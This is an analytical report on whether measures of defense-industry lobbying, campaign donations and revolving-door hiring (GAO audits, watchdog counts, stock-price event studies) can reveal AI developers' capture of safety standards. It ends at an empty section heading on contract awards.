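# What defense-industry lobbying and revolving-door hiring can teach about AI developers' influence over safety standards

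## What capture of AI safety standards means and why defense is offered as a comparison

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry steers rules or their enforcement away from the public interest and toward its own. Economists and political scientists developed the idea while studying railroads, airlines, trucking and broadcasting. More recently, people who work on AI policy have applied it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They worry about the capture of safety standards, which are the rules, official guidelines and agreed tests that set out what a developer must do or show about a model's risks. Governments need developers' help to write these standards because developers know more about their own models than any government does, and this gives developers a chance to shape the standards in their own favor.

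Defense contracting is a natural precedent to study because arms makers have hired former officials, lobbied and funded campaigns for decades, and auditors and economists have measured much of this activity. If that record shows how to detect and limit capture, people who oversee AI could use the same methods. Whether those methods would work for AI depends largely on how one defines capture.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter definition

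Most writing on capture goes back to the Chicago economist George Stigler's 1971 paper, *The theory of economic regulation*. Stigler began with the government's power to coerce, which companies lack. An industry can use that power to get cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Industries often prefer the other favors to cash, because newcomers will claim a share of the cash. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost American consumers about $5 billion a year, and refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if they had not had to split it with every new refinery. In return for such favors, the industry provides votes and resources such as campaign contributions, while each voter loses too little to bother learning about them. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily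 for its benefit."

Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture," and political scientists had described agencies as dominated by industry since the 1950s. Stigler supplied an economic mechanism and tried to test it using the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads competed with trucks mainly on short hauls, so he expected stricter limits where the average rail haul was short, and looser ones where farmers owned many trucks or the roads were good. The data fit these predictions. For four-wheel trucks, the three factors accounted for about half of the variation among 48 states, and each additional 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a limit roughly 2,900 pounds higher.

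But Carrigan and Coglianese relay an objection from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that applies to many studies of this kind. Thinly populated states may have longer rail hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set much the same truck weight limits.

With that sort of problem in mind, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, drew up a stricter definition. In their account an industry captures regulation when it knowingly and repeatedly pushes the rules, or their application, away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

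- offer a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn
- show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's
- show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A decision that benefits an industry is weak evidence of capture by itself. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, which spared existing stations new competition, and scholars came to treat this as a classic case of capture. But Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, that a search of the history found no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters. Listeners and manufacturers had also wanted the band left as it was. Similarly, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed President Trump's June 2026 executive order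 on frontier models, Fortune (2026) reported, but that does not show that they shaped it.

Carpenter and Moss accept that requiring proof of intent will miss some real capture, but they think false alarms are currently the more common error. That tradeoff seems harder to accept for AI safety, because a weak rule could cause harm well before anyone obtains the documents needed to prove intent.

Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter count a rule as worth having if its benefits minus its costs reach some threshold. Capture is weak if the rule still meets that threshold after the loss from capture is subtracted, and strong if it does not. Suppose a rule has benefits of 10, costs of 4 and a threshold of zero. If capture causes a loss of 3, the rule is damaged but still worth keeping. If the loss is 7, the public would do better to scrap or replace the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect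 that most real cases are weak, so they look for ways to limit capture and do not treat deregulation as the only cure.

### Weaker rules, or rules that burden rivals

Industries can push for weaker or stricter regulation. Moss and Carpenter use the term "corrosive capture" for efforts to weaken rules, block them or soften their enforcement. An example would be an AI developer that persuaded a legislature to drop a mandatory safety test, against the public interest. In "entry-barrier capture", the kind Stigler had in mind, established firms favor a rule because it will burden newcomers more. An example would be a developer that lobbied for an expensive license, knowing that it could afford one and a start-up could not.

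Safety rules made in good faith can also burden small rivals. The economist Sam Peltzman gives two examples, as recounted on the blog Conversable Economist (2022). Drug makers must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and large firms handle the costs of doing so better than small innovators. After the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, many smaller banks left the business. Neither example shows whether the large firms sought that effect.

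People who warn about capture in AI often have opposite dangers in mind. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society, who worried mostly that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) fears that large technology companies will shape any AI-specific statute to entrench themselves, and he would rather leave the field to general law on torts, contracts and fraud. Neither source settles which danger is greater, because the interviews were few and included no one from industry, and Dickinson argues largely from history and economic theory. Moss and Carpenter, writing about American regulation in general, think corrosive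 capture is now probably the more common form.

The direction of capture matters because the remedies conflict. A lighter rule may help if incumbents are using a licensing rule against start-ups, but it would give them what they wanted if they are weakening a testing requirement. Total lobbying spending does not show which is happening, since a company can spend the same amount on either.

### Lobbying, donations and the revolving door

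Lobbying is direct contact with lawmakers or regulators to inform or persuade them, as when a company's policy staff meet a senator's aides to argue against a reporting duty. Campaign donations are contributions toward a candidate's election, as when a contractor's political committee gives to members of Congress who write the defense budget. The revolving door is the movement of people between government and the firms it buys from or regulates. Moving from government to industry is "exit," and moving from industry to government is "entry." A 2021 ProMarket article on Stigler's legacy covers all three channels, saying that industries lobby, finance campaigns and reward politicians with jobs afterward.

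Carpenter and Moss illustrate exit with a member of the Federal Communications Commission who had been a pivotal vote in a series of industry-friendly decisions. Just over a year later, the member left to become a vice-president at Comcast, a company the commission regulated. They chose the case to show that a plausible claim of capture can still be far from proven.

Two competing hypotheses could explain such hires, and the Comcast hire is consistent with both. Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, firms hire officials to reward them for favors they did in office. For example, a contractor might hire a procurement officer in return for waiving a penalty for late delivery. Under the knowledge hypothesis, firms hire officials for their expertise, contacts and grasp of procedure. A contractor might want a retired Air Force engineer because the engineer knows how the service tests aircraft.

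Stigler leaned toward the view that industries reward officials. He conjectured that many politicians are lawyers because an industry can lawfully send business to a legislator's law firm, but would have to bribe a legislator who was a physician. Moss and Carpenter likewise think that implicit deals, through donations or the revolving door, are far more typical in the United States than outright purchase. Even if firms hire former officials for what they know, as the knowledge hypothesis holds, they are paying partly for contacts, which may get them a hearing that their critics cannot get.

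These are the channels that defense researchers can count, but they may not be the most important ones in AI. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, and 15 brought up agenda-setting, meaning industry's ability to decide which problems and measurements policymakers talk about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned industry influence over academics, and nine mentioned the selective release of information. Neither hiring from government nor campaign donations was among the top four. A comparison based on hires, lobbying and donations could therefore miss much of industry's influence, even if it measured those channels accurately.

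### Who sets AI safety standards

As of early December 2026, no single body sets AI safety standards, and the main U.S. federal arrangements are voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models by agreement with developers and writes nonbinding guidelines.

The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, is not binding either. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by January 31, 2027. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*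 quotes the White House as saying the controls are meant to keep models from reaching digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways." President Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The administration openly prefers self-regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president, at the signing, praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. A government may choose self-regulation because it believes in it, so the choice alone does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The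 auditors still warrant scrutiny, because Wei and colleagues list industry influence over private auditors as a channel of capture, and under the accord each developer hires its own.

Three states have passed binding laws on AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It imposes similar duties, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical incidents, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law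 firm Morrison Foerster.

Companies may choose whether to sign the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. The act binds developers that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, whether or not they sign the code.

How an investigator could test for capture depends on whether a standard is binding or voluntary. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests that one workable measure of the public interest is the intent of statutes that a legislature has passed and courts have upheld. An investigator could compare California's enforcement with the text of SB 53. The White House accord has no statute behind it, so the investigator would first have to argue for another measure of the public interest.

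### The argument from analogy

In steps, the case for learning from defense runs as follows:

1. Defense contractors' hiring of officials, lobbying and campaign donations form a pattern that outsiders can measure.
2. That pattern distorted public decisions.
3. AI developers show the same pattern.
4. So the same measures can reveal capture of AI safety standards, and the same remedies can limit it.

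Showing that the pattern is measurable requires data on how many former officials a contractor employs, how much it spends on lobbying, and which candidates it funds. Audits and disclosure filings can provide this data.

Distortion is much harder to establish. A researcher has to compare decisions in which firms differed in little but their connections, and rule out that the connected firms won because they were better at the work. Moss and Carpenter cite work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who shows that on complex subjects even regulators who are pursuing the public interest may depend on industry for information and end up with industry-friendly policy. That policy can be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation. McCarty's work is relevant to AI because AI is about as complex a subject as regulators face.

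Similar totals for AI developers would be a start, but they would also have to reflect similar behavior. A young company that hires its first policy staff from government may be looking for basic competence, while a contractor that hires the officer who managed its contract raises suspicion of a conflict of interest. Evidence for this premise therefore has to include who moved, which post they left, and what power they held over their new employer.

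Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the influence works by the same mechanism in both fields and the remedies worked in defense.

AI developers have not depended on government purchases for long, and buying weapons also differs from setting safety rules. When the government buys a weapon, a bad decision leaves traces in the price, the choice of bidder and whether the weapon works, and the losing bidders have good reason to complain. A safety rule compels companies to do something they might not otherwise do. Capture may consist of leaving a requirement out of the rule, which gives an auditor no invoice to examine. Every developer may gain from the omission, which leaves no losing bidder to object, and the risk falls on the scattered public, the group Stigler thought least likely to organize. A measure borrowed from defense would need some substitute for the contract,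 such as a record of what a rule required before the industry began trying to change it.

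## The defense record: audits of hiring, lobbying reports and campaign donations

Defense contractors' lobbying and donations are fairly easy to track because federal law requires regular disclosure of both. Hiring is harder to track because Congress repealed a reporting requirement in the mid-1990s, and contractors no longer have to keep count of the former officials they employ.

### How auditors counted the hires

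The best counts come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2008) covers the 52 companies that each won more than $500 million in Pentagon contracts in fiscal 2005. GAO obtained personnel files on the roughly 1.86 million people who left the Pentagon's military or civilian ranks from 2001 through 2006, and identified two groups whose later jobs the law may restrict. Senior officials were generals, admirals and top civilian executives. Acquisition officials were mid-ranking officers and civilians who worked on Pentagon purchasing, such as program managers and contracting officers.

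The auditors then compared Social Security numbers in those files with the pay records that the 52 companies had sent to the Internal Revenue Service. To isolate recent hires, they dropped any official whom a company had already been paying in 2003. They found 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials working for the companies in 2006. Seven companies employed 65 percent of them, and four companies employed none.

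GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) applied the same method to 14 large contractors and to people who left the Pentagon from 2014 through 2019. It found that in 2019 the contractors employed 1,718 former officials whom they had hired after 2016. Of these, 94 percent were acquisition staff. Only 75 were generals or admirals and 27 were senior civilians, so the typical hire was a mid-level official.

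The later audit covered far fewer companies, so the drop from 2,435 to 1,718 does not show that hiring declined. Ten companies have exact counts in both audits, if firms that later merged, such as Raytheon and United Technologies, are counted as one. Those ten employed 1,388 of these officials in 2006 and 1,697 in 2019, an increase of 22 percent.

### How many could have gone

A raw count also leaves out how many officials left government and did something else. GAO published the numbers needed to work this out.

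| Period in which people left, and contractors audited | Group | Left the Pentagon | Worked for the audited contractors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2006, 52 contractors | Senior and acquisition officials | 35,192 | 2,435 | 6.9% |
| | All others | 1,821,812 | 83,746 | 4.6% |
| 2014–2019, 14 contractors | Senior and acquisition officials | 100,660 | 1,718 | 1.7% |
| | All others | 1,397,222 | 35,314 | 2.5% |

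In the 2021 audit, the officials who worry critics of the revolving door were about a third less likely to be working for a big contractor than everyone else who left, including privates and office clerks. In the 2008 audit, they were about 50 percent more likely.

The rates behind the 2021 average also differ widely by rank. Of the 1,689 senior officials who left, 102 (6.0 percent) were working for the 14 contractors, compared with 1.6 percent of the 98,971 acquisition officials. Generals and top executives therefore joined at more than twice the rate of ordinary leavers, but they are so few that they have little effect on the total.

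It is unclear why the overall comparison flipped between the audits. The number of senior and acquisition officials leaving nearly tripled, even though total departures fell by about a fifth. GAO used the same grades and job categories both times and does not explain the change. The acquisition workforce may have grown, or the Pentagon may have labeled jobs as acquisition work more thoroughly, which would lower the hiring rate even if officials behaved no differently.

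These rates are also hard to compare because a mechanic leaving the Army at 24 needs a job, while a colonel retiring on a pension may not. The 2021 audit also left out the consulting and technical services firms that were among the biggest employers of former officials in 2006. Four of them (SAIC, Booz Allen Hamilton, CACI and Computer Sciences Corporation) accounted for 30 percent of the 2008 total, and an official who joined a firm like that in 2018 would appear in the 2021 figures to have stayed out of the industry. Finally, GAO states that the 1,718 excludes people hired before 2017 but is less clear about whether the 35,314 does. If it includes older hires, the 2.5 percent is too high for a fair comparison.

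So the table cannot establish that contractors avoid restricted officials, just as the figure of 1,718 alone cannot establish that they seek them out. The table does show why anyone who cites the number of officials a company has hired should also say how many were available.

### Hires who went back to familiar contracts

Only the 2008 audit examined whether the officials had held power over their new employers. GAO drew a random sample of 125 officials and asked their employers what each one had worked on before and after leaving the Pentagon. From the answers, it estimated that at least 422 officials could have been working on contracts that belonged to their former agency, office or command. At least nine could have been working on contracts they had overseen or made decisions about.

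Both numbers are minimums, because GAO drew its sample from the 1,263 officials whom the companies had identified, not from the 2,435 in the tax match, and published only the lower end of its margin of error. The 422 are a third of the 1,263, and the same share of 2,435 would be a little over 800, although officials missing from company records may not resemble the rest.

Neither number is a count of violations. The law allows a former official to work on an old contract once the cooling-off period has passed, or earlier if the work is behind the scenes. Employers gave justifications of this kind for the people in the sample. For example, twenty former Navy officials were working on Navy contracts, and their employers said that none was on a project they had been responsible for in the Navy. The companies were describing their own conduct on a sensitive subject, and GAO did not design the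 survey to catch wrongdoing. In 2021 GAO did not examine what the officials were working on, so there is no newer figure to compare with the 422 and the nine.

A head count also gives every hire the same weight. In 2008 GAO recalled the case of Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official who lined up jobs at Boeing for herself and two relatives while the company was seeking a $20 billion deal to lease tanker planes to the Air Force. Druyun went to prison, the government canceled the lease, and Boeing paid $615 million, partly over this case. An audit like GAO's would count Druyun as one hire, the same as a program manager who had never dealt with Boeing.

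### Weapons makers and commercial suppliers

Dividing the number of former officials at a company by the value of its contracts gives a rough sense of how heavily it recruits from its customer. The table uses GAO's figures for 2019.

| Contractor | Former officials | Pentagon contracts (billions) | Officials per billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Dynamics | 287 | $4.4 | 65 |
| Northrop Grumman | 289 | $4.8 | 60 |
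| Raytheon Technologies | 315 | $7.5 | 42 |
| FedEx | 48 | $1.2 | 39 |
| Lockheed Martin | 253 | $13.4 | 19 |
| McKesson | 10 or fewer | $2.7 | under 4 |

Raytheon had at least eleven times as many former officials per contract dollar as McKesson, a drug distributor, and Lockheed had at least five times as many. Commercial suppliers told GAO that they did not necessarily look for people with Pentagon experience. At one, only four or five employees worked on its single Pentagon contract, and most of the staff worked in warehouses.

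The knowledge hypothesis would predict this difference. A weapons maker spends years negotiating specifications, tests and changes with the Pentagon, so it has reason to pay for someone who understands the Pentagon's procedures, while a company that ships medicines from a catalog has little use for that person. But the quid pro quo hypothesis also predicts the difference, since an official managing a fighter program can hand out far more favors than one reordering medicines.

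A company's ratio of former officials to contract dollars seems to depend more on what it sells than on whether it belongs to the arms industry. FedEx, which GAO classed as a commercial supplier, had nearly the same ratio as Raytheon. In the 2008 audit, the highest ratios belonged to firms that sell their employees' time. Booz Allen Hamilton had 243 former officials and about $1.2 billion in contracts, or roughly 209 officials per billion dollars, while Boeing had 5 per billion. Oshkosh Truck had nearly $1.5 billion in contracts and no former officials.

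The ratios also depend heavily on which contracts one counts. *Profits of War* (Hartung and Semler, 2025) puts Lockheed's Pentagon contracts at $313 billion for 2020 through 2024, or about $63 billion a year in 2025 dollars. GAO's figure for 2019 was $13.4 billion. Growth and inflation are unlikely to explain such a large gap, so GAO probably counted a narrower set of contracts. Using $63 billion as the denominator lowers Lockheed's ratio from 19 to 4, close to the highest possible value for McKesson's, although a broader count might raise McKesson's contract total too. The order of companies in the table is probably more reliable than the differences between their ratios, but even the order could change.

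### What companies know about their own hires

GAO also asked the contractors to identify their own former officials, and compared the answers with the tax match. In 2008 the companies identified 1,263 people and the match found 2,435, so the companies had missed 48 percent. In 2021, ten contractors reported 816 people and the match found 1,149, a shortfall of 29 percent. The smaller shortfall may reflect progress, or it may be that the ten companies, which had agreed to supply data, keep better records than those that did not.

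Much of the gap could be poor record-keeping. Large contractors consist of business units with separate personnel systems, many of which do not flag former Pentagon staff. In 2008, 35 of the 47 companies that answered GAO's survey did not know how many former Pentagon employees they had hired since 2001. One contractor in the later audit said it would have had to search its files by hand. GAO could not find out why particular people were missing, because rules on taxpayer information prevented it from reconciling the two lists.

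Companies' descriptions of their own procedures were not much more reliable. Of the 30 companies that returned job histories in 2008, 24 had said they asked recruits for the Pentagon's written advice on which jobs they could take. Ten of those 24 produced no advice letters for the officials in the sample.

Any disclosure rule that relied on AI developers' own lists would probably have the same problem, even if every developer answered honestly. Checking the lists requires an independent source, and in defense, tax law prevents the Pentagon from obtaining the records that GAO matched, so the Pentagon cannot repeat the exercise itself. The two audits came 13 years apart, and Congress had to ask for each one, which is much too slow to detect capture while a standard is still being written.

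### Why the watchdog counts differ

Between audits, most published figures come from advocacy groups that work from public sources. In 2018 one of them, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), looked up the executives, directors and registered lobbyists of the 20 largest defense contractors. POGO's *Brass Parachutes* reported 645 instances in which one of these people had been a senior official, a military officer, a member of Congress or a senior congressional aide. A lobbyist with three contractors as clients counts three times, so the number of people is lower than 645. Many of the lobbyists worked for outside firms and would not have appeared on a contractor's payroll.

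POGO separately tracked Pentagon officials and officers at the rank of colonel or Navy captain and above who had left since 2008 and joined the industry within two years. It found at least 380, a quarter of them at the five largest contractors. POGO considers its numbers undercounts because it relied on sources such as company websites and LinkedIn profiles.

Almost 90 percent of the 645 instances POGO counted involved registered lobbyists, whereas 94 percent of the hires in GAO's 2021 audit were acquisition staff. These findings do not conflict, because POGO looked only at lobbyists, directors and top executives, and companies have many more lobbyists than directors. Its count excluded engineers and contracts managers.

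*March of the Four–Stars* (Hartung and Fisher, 2023) uses a similar figure to dismiss the knowledge hypothesis, the claim that former officers bring useful expertise. It cites a study from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, which found that over 90 percent of senior officials who enter the arms industry become lobbyists. But Warren's staff also counted only lobbyists, board members and executives, and found at least 672 of them at the top 20 companies in 2022 (ZNetwork, *Over 500 Former Government Officials Are Now Lobbying for Defense Contractors*). Their count therefore cannot show what share of all hires become lobbyists.

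Hartung and Fisher's own research suggests otherwise. They traced the 32 four-star generals and admirals who retired between June 2018 and July 2023 and found that at least 26 (81 percent) went to work for the arms industry. Only five joined lobbying firms. Fifteen became advisers or board members at small and medium-sized contractors, and others became consultants or joined investment firms with defense holdings.

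The 81 percent is far above the 6.0 percent of senior officials in GAO's 2021 data, partly because four-star officers are a very small elite group and partly because Hartung and Fisher counted many more kinds of work. Only five or six of the 32 (their brief gives both numbers) became directors, advisers or executives at one of the ten biggest contractors. An audit of 14 large companies would have missed most of the other jobs. It would also have missed most moves along a newer route, into investment firms. Hartung and Semler cite a New York Times investigation which found that at least 50 former Pentagon officials joined venture capital or private equity firms with military investments between 2019 and 2023. A count limited to the biggest companies will miss more as influence moves to start-ups and their investors.

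### Lobbying

Most totals for defense lobbying come from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that compiles disclosure filings. *Political Footprint of the Military Industry* (2024), by Taxpayers for Common Sense, uses OpenSecrets data to put the industry's lobbying spending at just over $139 million in 2023, paid to 904 lobbyists. The industry has spent more than $100 million a year for over two decades. According to Hartung and Semler, it had 950 lobbyists by 2024, 220 more than in 2020.

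Newer figures suggest that defense lobbying is still high. Six leading contractors spent about $21.2 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to POGO's *Top Military Contractors Poised to Profit from $1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget*. Bloomberg Government's *Annual Top Lobbying Firms Report Reveals $5.3 Billion Industry Spending in 2025* shows that lobbying filings on defense rose 14 percent from 2024 to 2025. The $5.3 billion covers all industries, so if defense spent about as much in 2025 as in 2023, its share was under 3 percent.

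These sums are small compared with the industry's sales. Private firms received $2.4 trillion in Pentagon contracts from 2020 through 2024, or roughly $480 billion a year. The industry's 2023 lobbying spending comes to about three cents for every $100 of contracts. The total doesn't show whether that money bought anything, and its small size isn't reassuring when the decisions at stake are worth so much more.

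About 72 percent of the industry's lobbyists in the 2022 election cycle, 627 of 869, had previously worked in government. At individual companies in 2023 the share was similar or higher:

- Lockheed Martin: 48 of 65
- Northrop Grumman: 29 of 36
- General Dynamics: 55 of 78
- Huntington Ingalls, a shipbuilder: 35 of 39

The definition is broad. It covers anyone who worked for a member of Congress, a congressional committee or a federal agency, including interns, so a retired admiral and a senator's former summer intern both count. There is also no comparison with other industries, where the share may also be high because lobbyists benefit from knowing how Congress works.

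Lobbyists must report their spending and the general subjects they raise, but many influential employees never register, so the disclosures miss them. POGO cites SAIC's senior vice president for government affairs, who was not a registered lobbyist while in that job.

### Donations to the members who write the defense budget

The defense industry gives less in campaign donations than it spends on lobbying, and its donations vary with the election cycle. Political committees, individuals and outside groups linked to the industry gave $53.6 million in the 2020 presidential cycle and $34.8 million in the 2022 midterm cycle, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. From 2017 to 2022, Republicans received nearly 57 percent of the money and Democrats just over 43 percent. The split is even enough that the industry is probably more interested in access to whoever holds power than in which party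 wins.

Where the money goes is more telling than how much there is. Hartung and Semler report that the industry concentrates much of its giving on members of the armed services committees, which set defense policy, and the defense appropriations subcommittees, which draft the Pentagon's budget. The latest figures fit this pattern. The industry gave nearly $5 million to members of Congress in early 2026, according to Military Times' *Defense contractors have donated millions to members of Congress, new report finds* (2026), which drew on an analysis of election filings by the news outlet NOTUS. Three members stood out:

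- Ken Calvert, the Republican chair of the House Defense Appropriations Subcommittee, received about $200,000.
- Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, received nearly $130,000.
- Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs that committee, received $68,000.

Together they received about 8 percent of the total, although they make up about half a percent of Congress.

Some of this has innocent explanations. Calvert was in a competitive race, which attracts money from all kinds of donors. Members with arms factories in their districts often seek seats on these committees and would favor defense spending even without donations. Military Times notes that the money is a small part of what members of Congress raise.

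Greg Williams of POGO told the paper that donations do not translate directly into contracts, and that the industry has recently put much of its effort into loosening the rules for defense purchasing. The paper gives the example of a bill to speed up procurement, which Smith and Rogers co-sponsored. Their sponsorship does not show that donations influenced them, since people with no stake in the industry also think the Pentagon buys too slowly. But the bill is a closer parallel to AI safety standards than a contract award would be, because here the companies want to change the rules that govern them.

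### The ban on contractor donations

All this giving takes place despite the Federal Election Campaign Act, which bars companies that hold or are negotiating for a federal contract from contributing to candidates, parties or political committees in federal elections. The ban is meant to keep companies from buying contracts with donations and politicians from demanding donations in return for contracts.

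The law allows two other sources of money. Executives and other employees may donate their own money, as Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey did when he gave Rogers $7,000. A contractor may also sponsor a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary contributions from the company's employees and shareholders. A manager might have $20 a month deducted from her pay, for example, and the PAC would pool it with her colleagues' contributions and give the money to candidates it chooses. The company may pay the PAC's running costs, but it may not add corporate money to the PAC's donations.

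Lockheed Martin's 2025 disclosure filing lists a $1,000 donation that July from the "Lockheed Martin Employees' Political Action Committee" to Representative Robert Aderholt's campaign. A PAC of this kind can normally give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. The PACs of Lockheed and RTX (formerly Raytheon) each gave Calvert $5,000 within a few days of each other in March 2026, according to NOTUS's *Defense Contractors Pump Big Money Into Congressional Campaign Accounts Amid Iran War*.

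The ban therefore restricts whose money a candidate receives and how much, but the candidate still knows which company's PAC sent the check. It also makes the statistics harder to interpret, because published totals for a company usually combine its PAC's donations with those of its employees. If an engineer donates to a candidate because of the candidate's position on abortion or taxes, that donation counts toward the arms industry's total.

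The ban has more effect on donations to super PACs, outside groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. A corporation can give them unlimited amounts of its own money unless it is a federal contractor, in which case it can give none. If an AI developer without federal contracts spends more on elections than Lockheed does, part of the difference may be that Lockheed is barred from making these donations.

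## What contractors gain: stock-price, contract and lobbying studies

Hiring counts and spending totals show only what contractors put into political connections. To measure what contractors gain, economists have studied share prices on the day of an appointment, contract awards in the years before and after a hire, and the fees that lobbyists earn.

### How an event study works

An event study uses share prices to estimate what a piece of news is worth to a company. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so if a company's former director joins the Pentagon and investors think this will bring the company more business, the price should rise as soon as they hear the news.

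But prices also move every day for other reasons. Researchers therefore use past trading to estimate how a share normally moves with the market:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. Suppose α is zero, β is 1.2, and the market rises 0.5 percent on the day of an announcement. The expected return is 0.6 percent, so if the share rises 1.4 percent, the abnormal return is 0.8 percent. A single share often moves more than that for no obvious reason, so researchers average over many announcements and hope that unrelated news cancels out.

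### When executives join the Pentagon

Luechinger and Moser (2014), in *The value of the revolving door*, applied this method to people nominated for Senate-confirmed posts in the Defense Department under presidents from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama. An earlier version of the paper (Luechinger and Moser 2012) gives the details. They traced the careers of 383 people and looked for ties to listed companies within two years before or after government service. After dropping thinly traded shares and days on which a company released other big news, such as its earnings, they were left with 85 announcements of entry into government and 85 of exit to industry.

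| Announcement | Events | Abnormal return, same day | Abnormal return, two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry, all | 85 | 0.82% | 0.84% |
| Entry, less expected | 39 | 1.20% | 1.40% |
| Entry, more expected | 46 | 0.49% | 0.37% |
| Entry, top posts | 46 | 1.18% | 1.36% |
| Entry, other posts | 39 | 0.39% | 0.23% |
| Entry, false dates | 563 | −0.02% | 0.09% |
| Exit, all | 85 | 0.79% | 1.05% |
| Exit, false dates | 586 | 0.09% | 0.03% |

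As a placebo test, Luechinger and Moser pretended that each appointment had come 30 to 150 trading days earlier. They found almost no effect, so the companies' shares weren't already rising faster than the market. In the 2014 version they also checked the closest competitors of the appointees' former companies. Those shares did not react, so the gain seems specific to the former company rather than shared across the industry. When nominees withdrew or died, their former companies' shares fell by an average of 0.52 percent, as one would expect if the tie was valuable, but with only 13 cases the drop could be chance.

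For a company worth $100 billion, 0.82 percent is $820 million, about six times what the whole defense industry spent on lobbying in 2023. The margin of error runs from roughly $290 million to $1.35 billion, and that range may be too narrow because the 85 events involve only 58 people and so are not fully independent. The average also gives small and large companies equal weight. One appointee probably can't raise a very large company's value by the same percentage as a small supplier's, so $820 million is better read as an illustration than as an estimate for Lockheed Martin.

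Earlier studies of single politicians had mixed results. Luechinger and Moser cite one that found the share prices of companies tied to Vice President Cheney did not react to news about his health, and another that found large gains for companies close to Timothy Geithner when he became the nominee for Treasury secretary in 2008.

Luechinger and Moser find it hard to explain the share-price gains from Pentagon appointments by anything other than conflicts of interest. But investors would bid up the shares whether they expected favoritism, better access or an honest preference for familiar products. Gerald Cann, for example, moved from General Dynamics to a senior Navy post and had to choose among three anti-submarine weapons, one of which he had developed at the company. A person in that position might pick the old design out of loyalty or because they sincerely thought it was the best, and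 the company and its share price would benefit equally either way.

### Correcting for what investors already knew

If investors already expect an appointment, its announcement moves the share price by only part of the appointment's value. Suppose they thought a nomination was 60 percent likely and the shares rose 0.8 percent when it became official. The price already included 60 percent of the appointment's value, so the rise reflects the other 40 percent, and the full value is 0.8 divided by 0.4, or 2 percent. Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2011), in *How Prediction Markets can Save Event Studies*, warn that results depend heavily on these prior odds and on how many days of price changes the researcher counts. They suggest taking the odds from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

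Koch, Luechinger and Moser (2024), in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, did this for executives and directors who joined the first Trump cabinet or the Biden cabinet. They matched prediction-market odds with share prices within the same day. After a nomination, the odds and share prices both rose strongly for the nominee and fell modestly for the runners-up. The fall makes the result more convincing, because general optimism about a business-friendly cabinet should have lifted shares in the runners-up's companies too. But cabinet members are few and unusually powerful, so the result may not apply to the mid-level officials who make up most of the hires GAO counted.

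### When officials leave for industry

The evidence on exits is weaker. The average gains of 0.79 percent on the day and 1.05 percent over two days are only marginally significant, and dropping the most extreme 5 percent of results at each end cuts the one-day figure to 0.49 percent. These hires are almost always unexpected, so Luechinger and Moser compare them with the less expected entries, which brought gains of 1.20 and 1.40 percent. Seniority made no clear difference. The one-day gain was 0.55 percent for hires from top posts and 1.00 percent for hires from lower ones.

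Even so, a stock-price gain on the day of hiring suggests that investors expect the official to be useful from now on. If the job were purely a reward for an old favor, the company would already have received the favor, and the announcement would bring only the cost of a salary. The gain therefore fits the knowledge hypothesis better than the quid pro quo hypothesis, although investors could also see the hire as a sign that the company expects more government business for some other reason.

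### Contract awards around a hire

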